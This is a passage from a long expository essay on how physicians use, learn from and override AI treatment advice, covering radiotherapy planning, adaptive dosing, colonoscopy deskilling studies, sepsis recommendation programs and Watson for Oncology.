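The guidance also recommends that hospitals collect examples of the AI's mistakes for new users to study. Hospitals should test the system at least once a year on a library of local scans, gradually adding new cases, because a new scanner or a different mix of patients can make it perform worse without anyone noticing. Staff may need to outline some patients entirely by hand so that they don't forget how, and a reviewer who has never outlined a parotid gland has little to compare the AI's outline with.

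Software might also help with the judgement that Willmann's experts found hard. *Comparing the Performance of Radiation Oncologists versus a Deep Learning Dose Predictor* (Kamath, Mercado and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model predicted the effect of the 54 changes on the dose more accurately than clinicians did, and within seconds. Such a prediction could direct the reviewer to the outlines that matter most. But like the traffic light for wrong advice, it could also make her less careful with an error wrongly marked as harmless.

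### Choosing a plan for a real patient

A plan can meet every dose limit and still be worse than another plan that nobody made. If a plan gives a high dose to 20% of the rectum, the physician can confirm that this is under the 25% limit, but she can't see that a different arrangement of beams would have reduced the share to 12%. If she is given both plans, she can compare them.

*Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment* describes a program that plans radiotherapy, tested by Chris McIntosh and his colleagues at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. The program had learned from the peer-reviewed plans of 99 men treated for prostate cancer. For a new patient, it found the most similar of these men and inferred a plan from theirs. According to UHN (2021), the hospital network that includes the centre, oncologists compared the program's plan with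 a radiation therapist's for each of 100 patients. They applied the same criteria to both and did not know which was which.

Oncologists chose the machine's plan 83% of the time in simulated comparisons, where the patients had already finished treatment and the choice had no consequences, but 61% of the time when patients were about to begin treatment and would receive the chosen plan. Overall, they found 89% of the machine's plans acceptable, and the process took 47 hours instead of 118.

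Dislike of AI can't explain the fall, because the oncologists weren't told which plan the AI had made. Some may have learned to recognise the style of its plans, but in the simulation they picked those plans far more often than the therapists', so any dislike would have had to affect their choices only when they were treating real patients.

The physicians may have examined the plans more closely when their choice affected treatment and found faults they had missed in the simulation. If so, 61% is the better guide to the quality of the machine's plans. Or they may have become more cautious and picked whichever plan looked more like the ones they normally deliver. In that case, they would have rejected some better but unfamiliar plans, and 83% might be the better guide. Their choices alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

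The two groups also consisted of different patients. UHN describes them as similar in demographics and disease, but the therapists may have made better plans for the second group, especially if they knew they were competing with a machine. Chance is a less likely explanation, since Hospital Healthcare gives a p-value of 0.02 for the difference. It adds that McIntosh and his co-authors could not fully account for the difference. The size of the fall is uncertain. If the groups were about equal in size, as the overall figure of 72% suggests, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 39 points.

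The researchers could narrow the possibilities by showing all 100 pairs to oncologists whose choices would not affect any patient's treatment. If these oncologists also chose the machine's plan less often in the second group, the plans themselves must have differed. If they chose it equally often in both groups, the original oncologists probably chose differently because their decisions had consequences for patients. Whether that change was for the better would depend on the patients' cancers and side effects over the following years.

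Most experiments on physicians and AI advice use written or simulated cases, in which nobody receives the treatment. They may overestimate how much bad advice gets through, if real consequences make physicians check more carefully, or underestimate how much good advice physicians reject, if real consequences make them more conservative. Princess Margaret's result is a reason to expect physicians to behave differently when treating real patients, but it doesn't establish how their behaviour will change.

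By the time the study appeared, the centre was using machine-made plans to treat most of its prostate cancer patients. According to UHN, building the software took about six months, and persuading the staff to accept it took more than two years. McIntosh and a co-author, Tom Purdie, receive royalties from a company for related technology. A hospital that adopts such a program to save time will presumably stop making the second plan, so its oncologists will lose the comparison that made the machine's plan easy to judge.

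### A new dose halfway through treatment

ARCliDS is a program that recommends how much radiation to give in each remaining fraction, based on how the patient has responded so far. Its developers trained it for non-small cell lung cancer and for hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. Lung patients normally have 30 fractions of 2 Gy, and the program recommends between 1.5 and 4 Gy for each of the last ten. Liver patients normally have five fractions of 10 Gy, with a month's break after the third, and it recommends between 1 and 15 Gy for each of the last two.

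The program predicts two results for every possible dose. The tumour control probability (TCP) is the chance that the dose stops the tumour from growing back where it was treated. The normal tissue complication probability (NTCP) is the chance that the dose causes a particular kind of harm, which for lung patients is inflammation of the lungs and for liver patients a marked loss of liver function. Both rise with the dose, so the program combines them in a score:

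score = TCP × (1 − NTCP).

If the two outcomes are independent, this is the probability that the patient's tumour is controlled without the complication. The table shows how it might work for an invented lung patient.

| Dose per fraction | TCP | NTCP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Gy | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 2.5 Gy | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| 3 Gy | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.59 |

2.5 Gy is best by this score, but the score counts tumour control with the complication as no better than a recurrence. Suppose a patient considers control with inflamed lungs 70% as good as control without. The value of a dose to him is then TCP × (1 − 0.3 × NTCP), which is 0.69 for 2.5 Gy and 0.72 for 3 Gy, so the higher dose is better for him.

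During training, the developers also gave the program bonus points for reaching certain goals. A lung dose earned two extra points if the predicted TCP was above 70% and the NTCP below 17.2%. The score itself can't exceed 1, so this bonus outweighs it. The program would therefore select a dose that just reached both goals over one with a higher score that narrowly missed one of them.

In *A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making in response-adaptive radiotherapy (ARCliDS)*, Niraula, Sun and colleagues (2023) based the predictions on detailed records of only 67 lung patients and 71 liver patients. They generated 10,000 artificial patients from these records to train the part of the system that recommends doses. They report that it improved on 74% of the bad past decisions in lung cancer and 30% in liver cancer, but they counted any change of dose in the right direction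 as an improvement. If a tumour had come back and the patient had no complication, any higher dose counted, even one high enough to injure them.

In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (2025), Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues asked 13 physicians and trainees at two American cancer centres to set doses for past patients, to see how physicians would use the program. Nine evaluators each set doses for eight lung patients, and eight evaluators each set doses for nine liver patients, for a total of 72 decisions per disease. They first chose a dose based on the scans, the treatment plan and other clinical information. They then saw the program's recommendation, its predictions for the whole range of doses and its uncertainty, and chose again.

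The evaluators changed 41 of the lung doses (57%) and 34 of the liver doses (47%). About three-quarters of the changes to lung doses were increases, and about three-quarters of the changes to liver doses were reductions. The further an evaluator's first dose was from the program's, the more they tended to change it. But no group repeated the task without the program, so some changes may have come from thinking about the patient a second time.

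One evaluator, number 7 in the study, first chose 7 Gy per fraction for a liver patient. The program recommended 4.2 Gy and the evaluator switched to 4 Gy. The weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards a recommendation, is

(4 − 7) / (4.2 − 7) = −3 / −2.8, or about 1.07.

The evaluator went slightly further than the recommendation, commenting that "omitting last two fractions should be an option" because the predicted chance of controlling the tumour was nearly the same at every dose. By that reasoning, a higher dose would have added risk to the liver with almost no benefit.

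The argument is good if the prediction is right, but the program had very little information about which doses are too low. The tumour had stayed under control in 95 of the 99 liver patients in the data, which left only four failures to learn from. Niraula and colleagues think this is why the program's curve was so flat. The first three fractions may have been enough for this patient, but the curve would look much the same if they had not been. If the screen had shown "4 failures among 99 patients" beside the curve, the evaluator could have taken the flat line less seriously.

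The same evaluator changed none of the eight lung doses. For one patient, the evaluator wrote that several high-quality trials had shown no benefit from raising the dose, and that "it's hard to have any confidence in these recommendations". This evidence from outside the program was stronger than any the program could provide. Trials that raise the dose for everyone can miss a benefit to a few patients. ARCliDS is designed to identify those patients, but a model built on 67 patients gives little reason to believe that it has.

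Even so, the trials are a reason to reject higher doses, but they have no bearing on a recommendation to lower the dose for a patient whose lungs are at risk. An evaluator who decided in advance to ignore the lung program would miss that advice, though the study doesn't report whether this happened.

Evaluator 8 also changed no lung doses, but gave all eight recommendations the highest trust rating, 5 out of 5. Part of the rating came from agreeing with the recommended range, so this evaluator's original doses may have been close enough to the advice that changing them seemed unnecessary. Or the evaluator may have found the advice reasonable and still preferred the original doses. In either case, the trust rating would have been a poor predictor of whether the evaluator changed the doses.

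### Why agreement rose

The evaluators' doses were more alike after they saw the recommendations. Niraula and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in doses that comes from differences between patients rather than between evaluators. It rose from 0.10 to 0.20 for lung cancer and from 0.12 to 0.20 for liver cancer. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap, and even at 0.20, a patient's dose depended largely on who chose it.

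Less variation between physicians sounds like an improvement, since two patients with the same disease shouldn't receive different doses because they saw different doctors. But any shared recommendation can have this effect. Suppose that two physicians first choose doses x₁ and x₂, and both move a share w of the way towards the same advice, a. The difference between their final doses is

[x₁ + w(a − x₁)] − [x₂ + w(a − x₂)] = (1 − w)(x₁ − x₂).

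The advice cancels out. If both move halfway, the gap between them halves, whether the recommended dose was excellent or dangerous.

Suppose the best dose for a patient is 9 Gy and three physicians choose 6, 9 and 12 Gy. Their average error is 2 Gy. They then see a recommendation of 4 Gy, and each moves halfway towards it, to 5, 6.5 and 8 Gy. The range of their doses shrinks from 6 Gy to 3 Gy, but their average error grows to 2.5 Gy.

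Nobody knows the best dose for each patient, so Niraula and colleagues used the program's own predictions to judge which had happened in their study. They compared the predicted score of each changed dose with that of the evaluator's first choice. This favours the program, because a physician who follows its advice moves towards a dose that it predicts will do well. Even so, the scores hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gain was 0.001 for lung cancer and 0.006 for liver cancer, and the median lung score fell slightly.

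Niraula and colleagues report no evidence that the evaluators relied on the program too much, but the study could not have detected over-reliance because there was no right answer to compare their decisions with. The researchers recommend a randomised trial in patients who are about to be treated, which could compare tumour control and complications with and without the program.

Such a trial would also test the program on new patients. Its predictions would probably be worse for them than for the 17 patients in the study, who came from the data that the developers had used to train it. If the predictions got worse and physicians gave them the same weight, the physicians' doses would converge just as much.

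## Learning from recommendations and their results

A physician who changes a radiation dose to match a program's recommendation may have learned nothing. Without the program, she might choose the same dose for her next patient as she would have a year earlier.

### Three things to learn or lose

A physician learns medicine from a recommendation when she gains knowledge she can use without the program. For example, if the program keeps halving the dose of a drug in patients with weak kidneys, she might look up why, find that the drug leaves the body through the kidneys, and halve the dose herself next time. She learns how reliable the program is by finding out when its advice is sound, for example by discovering that it uses old kidney results. She has kept her own skill if she can still work out a dose after years of the program doing it for her.

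A physician who learns, correctly, that a program nearly always gets the dose right has good reason to stop working doses out herself, and may then forget how. Besides this deskilling, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) list two other dangers in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*. "Never-skilling" means that a trainee who relies on AI fails to develop an essential skill, and "mis-skilling" means that AI errors or bias reinforce incorrect behaviour.

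Better results with AI don't show that physicians have questioned, learned from or rejected its recommendations. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. Endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera, found more adenomas (growths that can become cancer) when software pointed out suspicious areas. They could have done so without learning anything. The review calls the effect on later performance without AI the priority question for research.

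To find out whether physicians learn from an AI's recommendations, researchers have to test them on later cases without the AI. Suppose physicians score 70% alone and 85% with a program, and the hospital switches the program off after a year. If they now score 78% alone, their own skill has improved, and if they score 62%, it has declined. Researchers couldn't tell which had happened from the scores with the program, because those might have been 85% all year in either case.

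The test also needs a comparison group, because physicians learn from a year of practice anyway. If colleagues who never used the program improved from 70% to 76%, and those who used it improved to 73%, the program probably slowed their learning.

To test whether physicians have learned how reliable the program is, researchers need to leave it on and count how much of its wrong advice and how much of its right advice the physicians reject.

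### When results make bad advice look good

The results of treatment can make a useless recommendation look good, so physicians may not discover a system's faults by seeing what happens to their patients.

In a hypothetical clinic, an AI system selects 100 patients for a drug. The physician gives the drug only to them, and 70 recover. The same 70 would have recovered without it. But she sees 70 apparent successes and can attribute the 30 failures to severe illness, so these results give her no reason to doubt the system.

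*When Success Is Not Enough*, a paper on how people judge treatments, gives the comparison she needs, which amounts to

effect = P(recovery | treated) − P(recovery | untreated).

Suppose a physician gives a drug to 100 patients and 70 recover. The drug's effect is the probability of recovery with it minus the probability without it. If 70% would have recovered untreated, the effect is 0.70 − 0.70 = 0. If only 20% would have recovered untreated, the effect is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, and the drug is excellent. The physician would see the same 70 recoveries in both cases.

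A physician could look at the patients the system did not select, but they may have been different from the start. For example, the system might pick people who are likely to recover anyway.

| Share who recover | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the system selects | 70% | 70% |
| Patients it does not select | 40% | 40% |

The drug has no effect on any patient. But the physician can observe only the selected patients with the drug (70%) and the others without it (40%), so the 30-point difference seems to show that the drug works and that the system selects the patients who benefit from it.

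To expose this, researchers would have to randomly assign the patients the system selects to receive the drug or not, then compare the results. To check whether the system picks the patients who benefit most, they would have to do the same with patients it does not select. A physician can't withhold an established treatment just to learn from the result, so these comparisons usually require a formal trial.

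### 223 physicians and a fictitious disease

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested whether physicians would learn from results that included untreated patients. They recruited doctors through an online survey platform and analysed answers from 223 of them. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with "Lyndsay syndrome". An AI had supposedly classified 30 of these patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to treat and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

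The labels did not indicate who would benefit, because the drug worked equally well for everyone in one experiment and for nobody in the other. Afterwards, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference in recovery with and without the drug.

| | Effective drug (105 physicians) | Ineffective drug (118 physicians) |
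|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Correct rating for both types | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

The doctors rated the useless drug almost as highly as the effective one. The recovery rate among treated patients was the same in both experiments, so the doctors seem to have judged the drug largely by those patients and given little weight to untreated ones. Some may have understood "effective" to mean the share of treated patients who recover, which was 70%. This would explain the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients but not the lower ratings for other patients.

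With the useless drug, the average doctor left about 25 of the 60 patients untreated and would have seen about 18 of those 25 recover. Those recoveries were enough to raise serious doubts about the drug.

Doctors gave the effective drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 19 of those 30 would have recovered on average, compared with about 14 of the 30 "less sensitive" ones. A doctor who only counted recoveries under each label would have concluded that the AI had classified the patients well, even though the doctors' own choices produced the difference.

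In both experiments, doctors who treated more of the "less sensitive" patients rated the drug more effective for them. They may have based their ratings on the recoveries they saw after treatment, but doctors who already thought the drug worked would also have given it more often.

The experiments had no group without labels and no group with labels from a human expert, so they can't show how much of the effect came from AI. Members of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier version that did not attribute the labels to an AI, so the problem is probably not specific to AI. But AI may make it more common by labelling more patients.

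Vinas and colleagues concede that the doctors' deference may have been sensible rather than biased. The doctors knew nothing about the disease and did not know whether anyone had tested the AI. Trusting the label would have been reasonable for the first few patients, but less so as results accumulated. The instructions also said that nobody had yet proved the drug effective.

A physician treating a real disease might already know how often patients recover untreated, which the doctors in these experiments had to learn, and she could use a patient's history to question a label. But she would usually get worse feedback than they did. Patients she doesn't treat may never come back, and those she does treat may take months to recover while receiving other treatments. The experiments are good evidence that physicians can fail to learn from clear results, but they can't be used to estimate how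 often physicians hold false beliefs about real drugs.

### Less detection on days without AI

The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy. This is diagnostic work, although the endoscopist can remove an adenoma during the examination. Researchers commonly measure an endoscopist's performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

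*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

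| | Before AI | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination hardly changed.

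Nobody randomised endoscopists to use AI or not, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the fall in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The share of men also rose, which should have increased detection, and the median age fell slightly, which should have reduced it.

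Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report withdrawal time, the time the endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Busier endoscopists may have hurried, which would have made them miss more adenomas even if they had never used AI. Zhou also found it unclear whether the centres had randomised all the patients examined without AI in the later period.

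Another reason for doubt is that the endoscopists detected adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced, although this difference could be due to chance. If AI had weakened only their performance without it, they should have done at least as well with it as before. Perhaps their own detection fell so far that the software made up for only half of the loss, or something else, such as the heavier workload, reduced detection both with and without AI.

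If AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may have become less attentive without losing skill. Three months seems too short for someone with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less while using polyp-detection software, and another in which physicians detected less on mammograms when they expected help from AI. Attention may recover faster than a lost skill, but a missed adenoma harms the patient either way.

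Deskilling could also distort trials of the AI. In the later period, detection was 2.9 points higher with AI than without it, but even with AI it was 3.1 points lower than before the centres had AI. Budzyń and colleagues argue that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with endoscopists whose skills had already declined from using AI. Zhou replies that this depends on whether the endoscopists in each trial's comparison group had been using AI.

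### After the AI is removed

A Norwegian trial tested what happens when endoscopists stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI detection software. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

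| Examinations with such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced endoscopists found significantly more polyps with the software, but there is no good evidence that they kept the gain. The rate of 36.3% after AI is misleading because three of the four endoscopists with the lowest rates at the start did few examinations in the last period. Once the researchers accounted for differences between endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before AI (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The endoscopists also had well over a year of extra practice between the first and last periods, and without a comparison group, the trial can't separate the effect of that practice from the effect of AI.

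The experienced endoscopists showed no significant loss. The confidence interval is compatible with their final rate being anywhere from roughly 23% to 31%, so a moderate loss or a small gain remains possible. They also found no more polyps with the software than without it. Perhaps they paid it little attention and so had little reason to become dependent on it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies are compatible. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the harm may be real but temporary. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura in which detection without AI did not decline after a hospital introduced the software. Endoscopists who already had high detection rates improved faster, and those with low rates showed no significant change. Over three years, though, endoscopists could have improved for many reasons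 other than the software.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) does report a lasting gain from training with AI. It compared three endoscopists who had trained with detection software and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 examinations that each performed without AI after finishing training. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others (a difference of 5.3 percentage points before rounding, 95% confidence interval 2.9 to 7.6). They also found more sessile lesions, flat growths that are easy to miss (12.5% compared with 7.1%).

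This is the right kind of test, since the AI was off. The interval is too narrow, though, because it treats the study as a comparison of 6,000 patients when it is also a comparison of six endoscopists. Suppose that endoscopists' true detection rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, whatever their training. The difference between the averages of two groups of three then has a standard error of

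√(5²/3 + 5²/3), or about 4.1 points,

so a gap of 5.3 points could easily arise by chance. The assumed variation is not large. Before using AI, the inexperienced Norwegians' polyp detection rates ranged from 22% to 46%. The study was also retrospective, and trainees were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of training.

The AI-trained endoscopists took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, although withdrawal times were missing for 38% of examinations. Orzeszko and colleagues think that the frequent alerts during training taught the endoscopists to inspect the bowel carefully. If so, they learned a habit that does not depend on the software. A trainee who follows recommended doses has no obvious way to learn a similar habit, because an alert makes an endoscopist look at the bowel again, while a recommended dose can let a prescriber skip the chart.

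*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling only in the Polish study. The later colonoscopy research leaves it uncertain whether AI weakens physicians' skills, and is even weaker evidence about prescribing. To find out, researchers could ask physicians who use a dosing program to choose doses for a set of cases without it, then repeat the test a year later and compare them with physicians who never had the program.

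### Supervising a trainee who uses AI

A trainee who has never chosen a treatment alone has no earlier skill to fall back on. Abdulnour and colleagues accept that handing routine tasks to AI can free a learner's attention for harder ones, but they see a danger in handing over the reasoning itself. In one study they cite, more than a third of advanced medical students missed an LLM's wrong answers to clinical scenarios.

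Their proposed remedy, DEFT-AI, is a structure for a conversation between a supervisor and a learner who has used AI. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of teaching slides, goes through the steps. Suppose that a trainee has consulted an LLM about the 84-year-old with pneumonia and proposes the full dose of the blood thinner. The conversation might go like this:

1. **Diagnosis:** The supervisor asks what the trainee herself thinks about the case and what she typed into the LLM. It may turn out that she had no view before she asked.
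2. **Evidence:** The supervisor asks what supports the full dose and what counts against it, and whether the trainee read the sources that the LLM cited. She opens the trial and sees that it included only outpatients.
3. **Feedback:** The trainee considers where her reasoning differed from the LLM's and which was right. She had worried about his kidneys but dropped the point when the LLM didn't mention it.
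4. **Teaching:** The supervisor explains how acute illness affects the kidneys, and that an LLM can't allow for a blood test nobody has given it.
5. **AI recommendation:** They agree how she should use the LLM next time, perhaps by writing down her own dose first.

The conversation covers all three kinds of learning. The trainee learns some medicine, finds out one way the LLM fails, and practises her own reasoning. AAAAI (2026), the American society for allergy specialists, recommends the method to supervisors in a handout on AI. The method can be difficult in practice because the supervisor may know less about AI than the trainee. UCSF's *Latest Publications on AI in Medical Education* (2025) says that many learners will have more experience with AI than their teachers, who are expected to learn alongside them.

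Abdulnour and colleagues' review proposes a way of teaching, DEFT-AI, and does not test it. The proposal is sensible but needs testing, because physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the AI advice they received contained errors. A trial could randomise supervisors to use DEFT-AI or teach as usual, then test their trainees on new cases, some without AI and some with wrong AI advice.

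The AAMC, the association of American medical schools, wants schools to test whether learners can use AI appropriately in realistic scenarios and recognise its limitations. If the AI is available throughout such a test, a student who can't treat the patient without it may still pass.

### Audits, reviewed overrides and practice without AI

An outcome audit collects many patients' results and reports them to the physicians who treated those patients. Zhou's hospital, Stanford, monitors each endoscopist's detection rates and withdrawal times and helps those with low detection rates improve. It also tried a detection program for three months. The adenoma detection rate was 40.1% with the program and 41.8% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the endoscopy unit stopped using the program. This test shows that a hospital can check whether a tool benefits its own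 patients, but it did not examine whether audits improve physicians' performance.

Auditing treatment is harder because the hospital needs to know how similar patients did without it. The hospital would also need about 350 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between recovery rates of 70% and 60%. A physician who treats two such patients a week would take more than three years to treat 350, so hospitals would probably have to pool their results.

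An audit should also show physicians the cases they are inclined to overlook. *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment* recommends pointing out patients who recover without a treatment and those who take it but do not recover. A programme for high-school students has used this approach. Explaining how a comparison works may not be enough. In *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients*, telling volunteers that chance had decided who took a drug did not weaken their false belief that it worked.

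Physicians can get feedback on individual decisions by having a colleague review cases in which they rejected the AI's advice and judge whether they had good reason to. But a hospital that reviews only rejected recommendations will find under-reliance and miss over-reliance, so it also needs to review a sample of those that physicians accepted. The reviewer should see only the information available at the time, not the outcome. Feedback can change behaviour, as it did for one of the Cypriot radiographers who saw how little they were editing, but the new decisions are not necessarily better.

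Practice without AI could both preserve skills and measure them. But the Polish endoscopists worked without AI in 47% of the examinations in the later period, so if AI did cause their detection rate to fall, that much practice was not enough to prevent it. They might have done better if someone had shown them what they were missing.

Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study tested whether practice without AI works as a remedy. Such a test would randomise physicians to different amounts of practice. Physicians could practise treatment decisions without putting anyone at risk. A hospital could remove the program's advice from past patients' records and ask physicians to choose a drug and dose for ten of these patients every few months. Specialists could agree in advance on the acceptable range of choices for each patient. The physicians would then learn which of their choices fell outside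 that range, and the hospital would learn whether their scores were falling.

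## Ignoring, amending and overriding advice in practice

Before a hospital can review the advice its physicians rejected, it has to decide what counts as a rejection. Suppose a program recommends 500 millilitres of fluid and a small dose of a vasopressor for a patient with sepsis. The physician might not look at the screen. She might give the fluid without the vasopressor, or half of each. She might give the fluid now and decide about the vasopressor in two hours, or ring a senior colleague first. Or she might override the whole recommendation and record her reason. A log that only compares orders with recommendations would show most of these responses as the same disagreement.

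### Negotiating with a sepsis program

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) records how 24 clinicians at an American hospital group handled AI treatment advice. Fifteen were senior intensive-care physicians, three were physicians in specialist training, and six were advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, who also make treatment decisions in sepsis.

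Over a video call, each clinician read four real patients' records, thought aloud, and chose whether to increase, reduce or maintain the fluid and the vasopressor. They saw no AI advice for the first patient. For the other three, they saw recommendations from a version of the AI Clinician that the researchers had retrained on 18,143 patients. The researchers had picked moments when these recommendations differed from what physicians had most often done, so the clinicians probably had more to object to than they would in ordinary use. The researchers then sorted the clinicians into four groups.

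| Group | Clinicians | Decisions with advice | Advice had no apparent influence | Clinician changed to the full recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Negotiate | 12 | 36 | 18 | 6 |
| Consider | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Trust | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The advice apparently changed nothing in 45 of the 72 decisions. Clinicians switched to the full recommendation in 12 and took some of it in the other 15. Yet their choices for both treatments matched the program's in 30 decisions (about 42%). Many of those matches must have been coincidence, because clinicians who had seen no advice made the same choice as the program 33% of the time.

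The "negotiate" group amended the advice in several ways. One clinician was about to follow a recommendation to start a vasopressor, noticed that the patient had received no fluid, and decided to give some too. Another accepted that the patient might need a vasopressor but would have given fluid first and waited a couple of hours. A senior physician who already agreed with the general plan was happy to take the exact volume from the program because that meant one less decision to make.

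Other clinicians found the volumes absurd. One said that 75 millilitres over four hours was "like sprinkling water on her". The program's dose levels were low, probably because patients had received little fluid in most four-hour blocks. The clinician had noticed a fault in the program's design, and could reasonably reject the volume while still considering whether the patient needed fluid.

Clinicians were more willing to accept advice they disagreed with when the patient seemed stable. They also weighed the program's evidence. One physician wanted to restart a vasopressor but gave fluid instead, after a chart showed that very few physicians had restarted one in similar patients. Another rejected a recommendation because the explanation cited low blood urea, which didn't seem to be a reason to prefer fluid.

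An amendment can be worse than either the original recommendation or the physician's own plan, because the AI Clinician scores fluid and vasopressor as a pair. For example, it might score the two together at 80, fluid alone at 79 and a vasopressor alone at 60. Dropping the vasopressor would then lower the score by only 1 point, but dropping the fluid would lower it by 20. Sivaraman and colleagues noticed that the program often gave several pairs similar scores, so many amendments may have been harmless by this measure, but a physician who sees only the top recommendation can't tell which ones are.

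The count of 45 decisions without influence depends on what clinicians said aloud, and they may not have noticed every influence. One clinician in the "ignore" group kept to the original plan but admitted that the advice had raised doubts about it. Clinicians matched the unaided choice of most of the senior physicians 50% of the time when they had advice and 63% of the time when they did not. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is a reason to doubt that rejected advice has no effect.

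### Grounds for refusal

A physician has good grounds for refusing advice when something about the patient or the evidence makes another course better.

The program may lack information that the physician could get by examining the patient. Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want to do so at the bedside. A physician could test a recommendation for more fluid, for example, by raising the patient's legs, which sends blood back to the heart much as a dose of fluid would. If the heart pumps no more than before, more fluid is unlikely to help.

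The patient may have a contraindication, a condition that makes the treatment dangerous. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) invented a patient whose sepsis came from infected, leaking heart valves and whose blood pressure was already high. The unsafe advice was to raise the vasopressor dose sharply, which would have made the heart pump against more resistance and probably pushed more blood back through the leak.

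The patient may differ from the people the program was tested on. For example, a program tested on very few pregnant women might recommend a vasopressor for a woman who is 24 weeks pregnant because her blood pressure is low. Blood pressure normally falls in the middle of pregnancy, so the physician has a definite reason to think the program is treating a normal reading as a sign of danger.

There may be stronger evidence against the advice. Suppose a program trained on old records recommends a fluid that hospitals used widely at the time, but a large randomised trial has since found that the fluid increased deaths in sepsis. The trial should outweigh the recommendation. A conflict with a guideline can be a weaker reason to reject the advice. Eight of Sivaraman's clinicians expected the program to follow the usual guidance, which is to give fluid first and add a vasopressor if the blood pressure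 stays low. But that guidance allows for variation between patients, and some research supports starting vasopressors earlier.

Finally, the patient may not want the treatment. A program recommends adding oxaliplatin to a violinist's chemotherapy because the drug slightly improves survival. It can also leave lasting numbness in the fingers, and she decides the gain is not worth the risk to her playing. Even if the program is right about survival, her physician should not give the drug.

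Habit is a weaker reason to reject advice. Five of the clinicians, mostly experienced ones, judged the program by whether it agreed with their own practice, and one said that advice that differed from it was not useful. Advice that only repeats their practice can't improve it, even if that practice is excellent. In the Hindustan Times, Gupta worries about experienced doctors who dismiss AI and younger ones who accept it uncritically.

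Dislike of a program is also a poor reason to reject its advice, even when the dislike is justified. A physician who has received three irrelevant warnings in a row has learned something about the software, but she still doesn't know whether the fourth is right. Fear of blame is another poor reason for a decision, and it is harder to spot because it can look like caution. A physician may believe that an unusually low dose is best for her patient but give the standard one because nobody would criticise her for it if he died. Whether she would be legally liable is a separate question.

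It may help to ask the physician what finding would have made her follow the advice. The physician who raised the patient's legs would have given the fluid if the heart had pumped more. One who can't think of any such finding is probably acting from habit or dislike.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, is the best-known example of treatment advice that clinicians disputed. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, helped to train it. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described some of its advice as unsafe and incorrect. In one test, the program recommended bevacizumab for a hypothetical patient with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carried a warning about serious bleeding.

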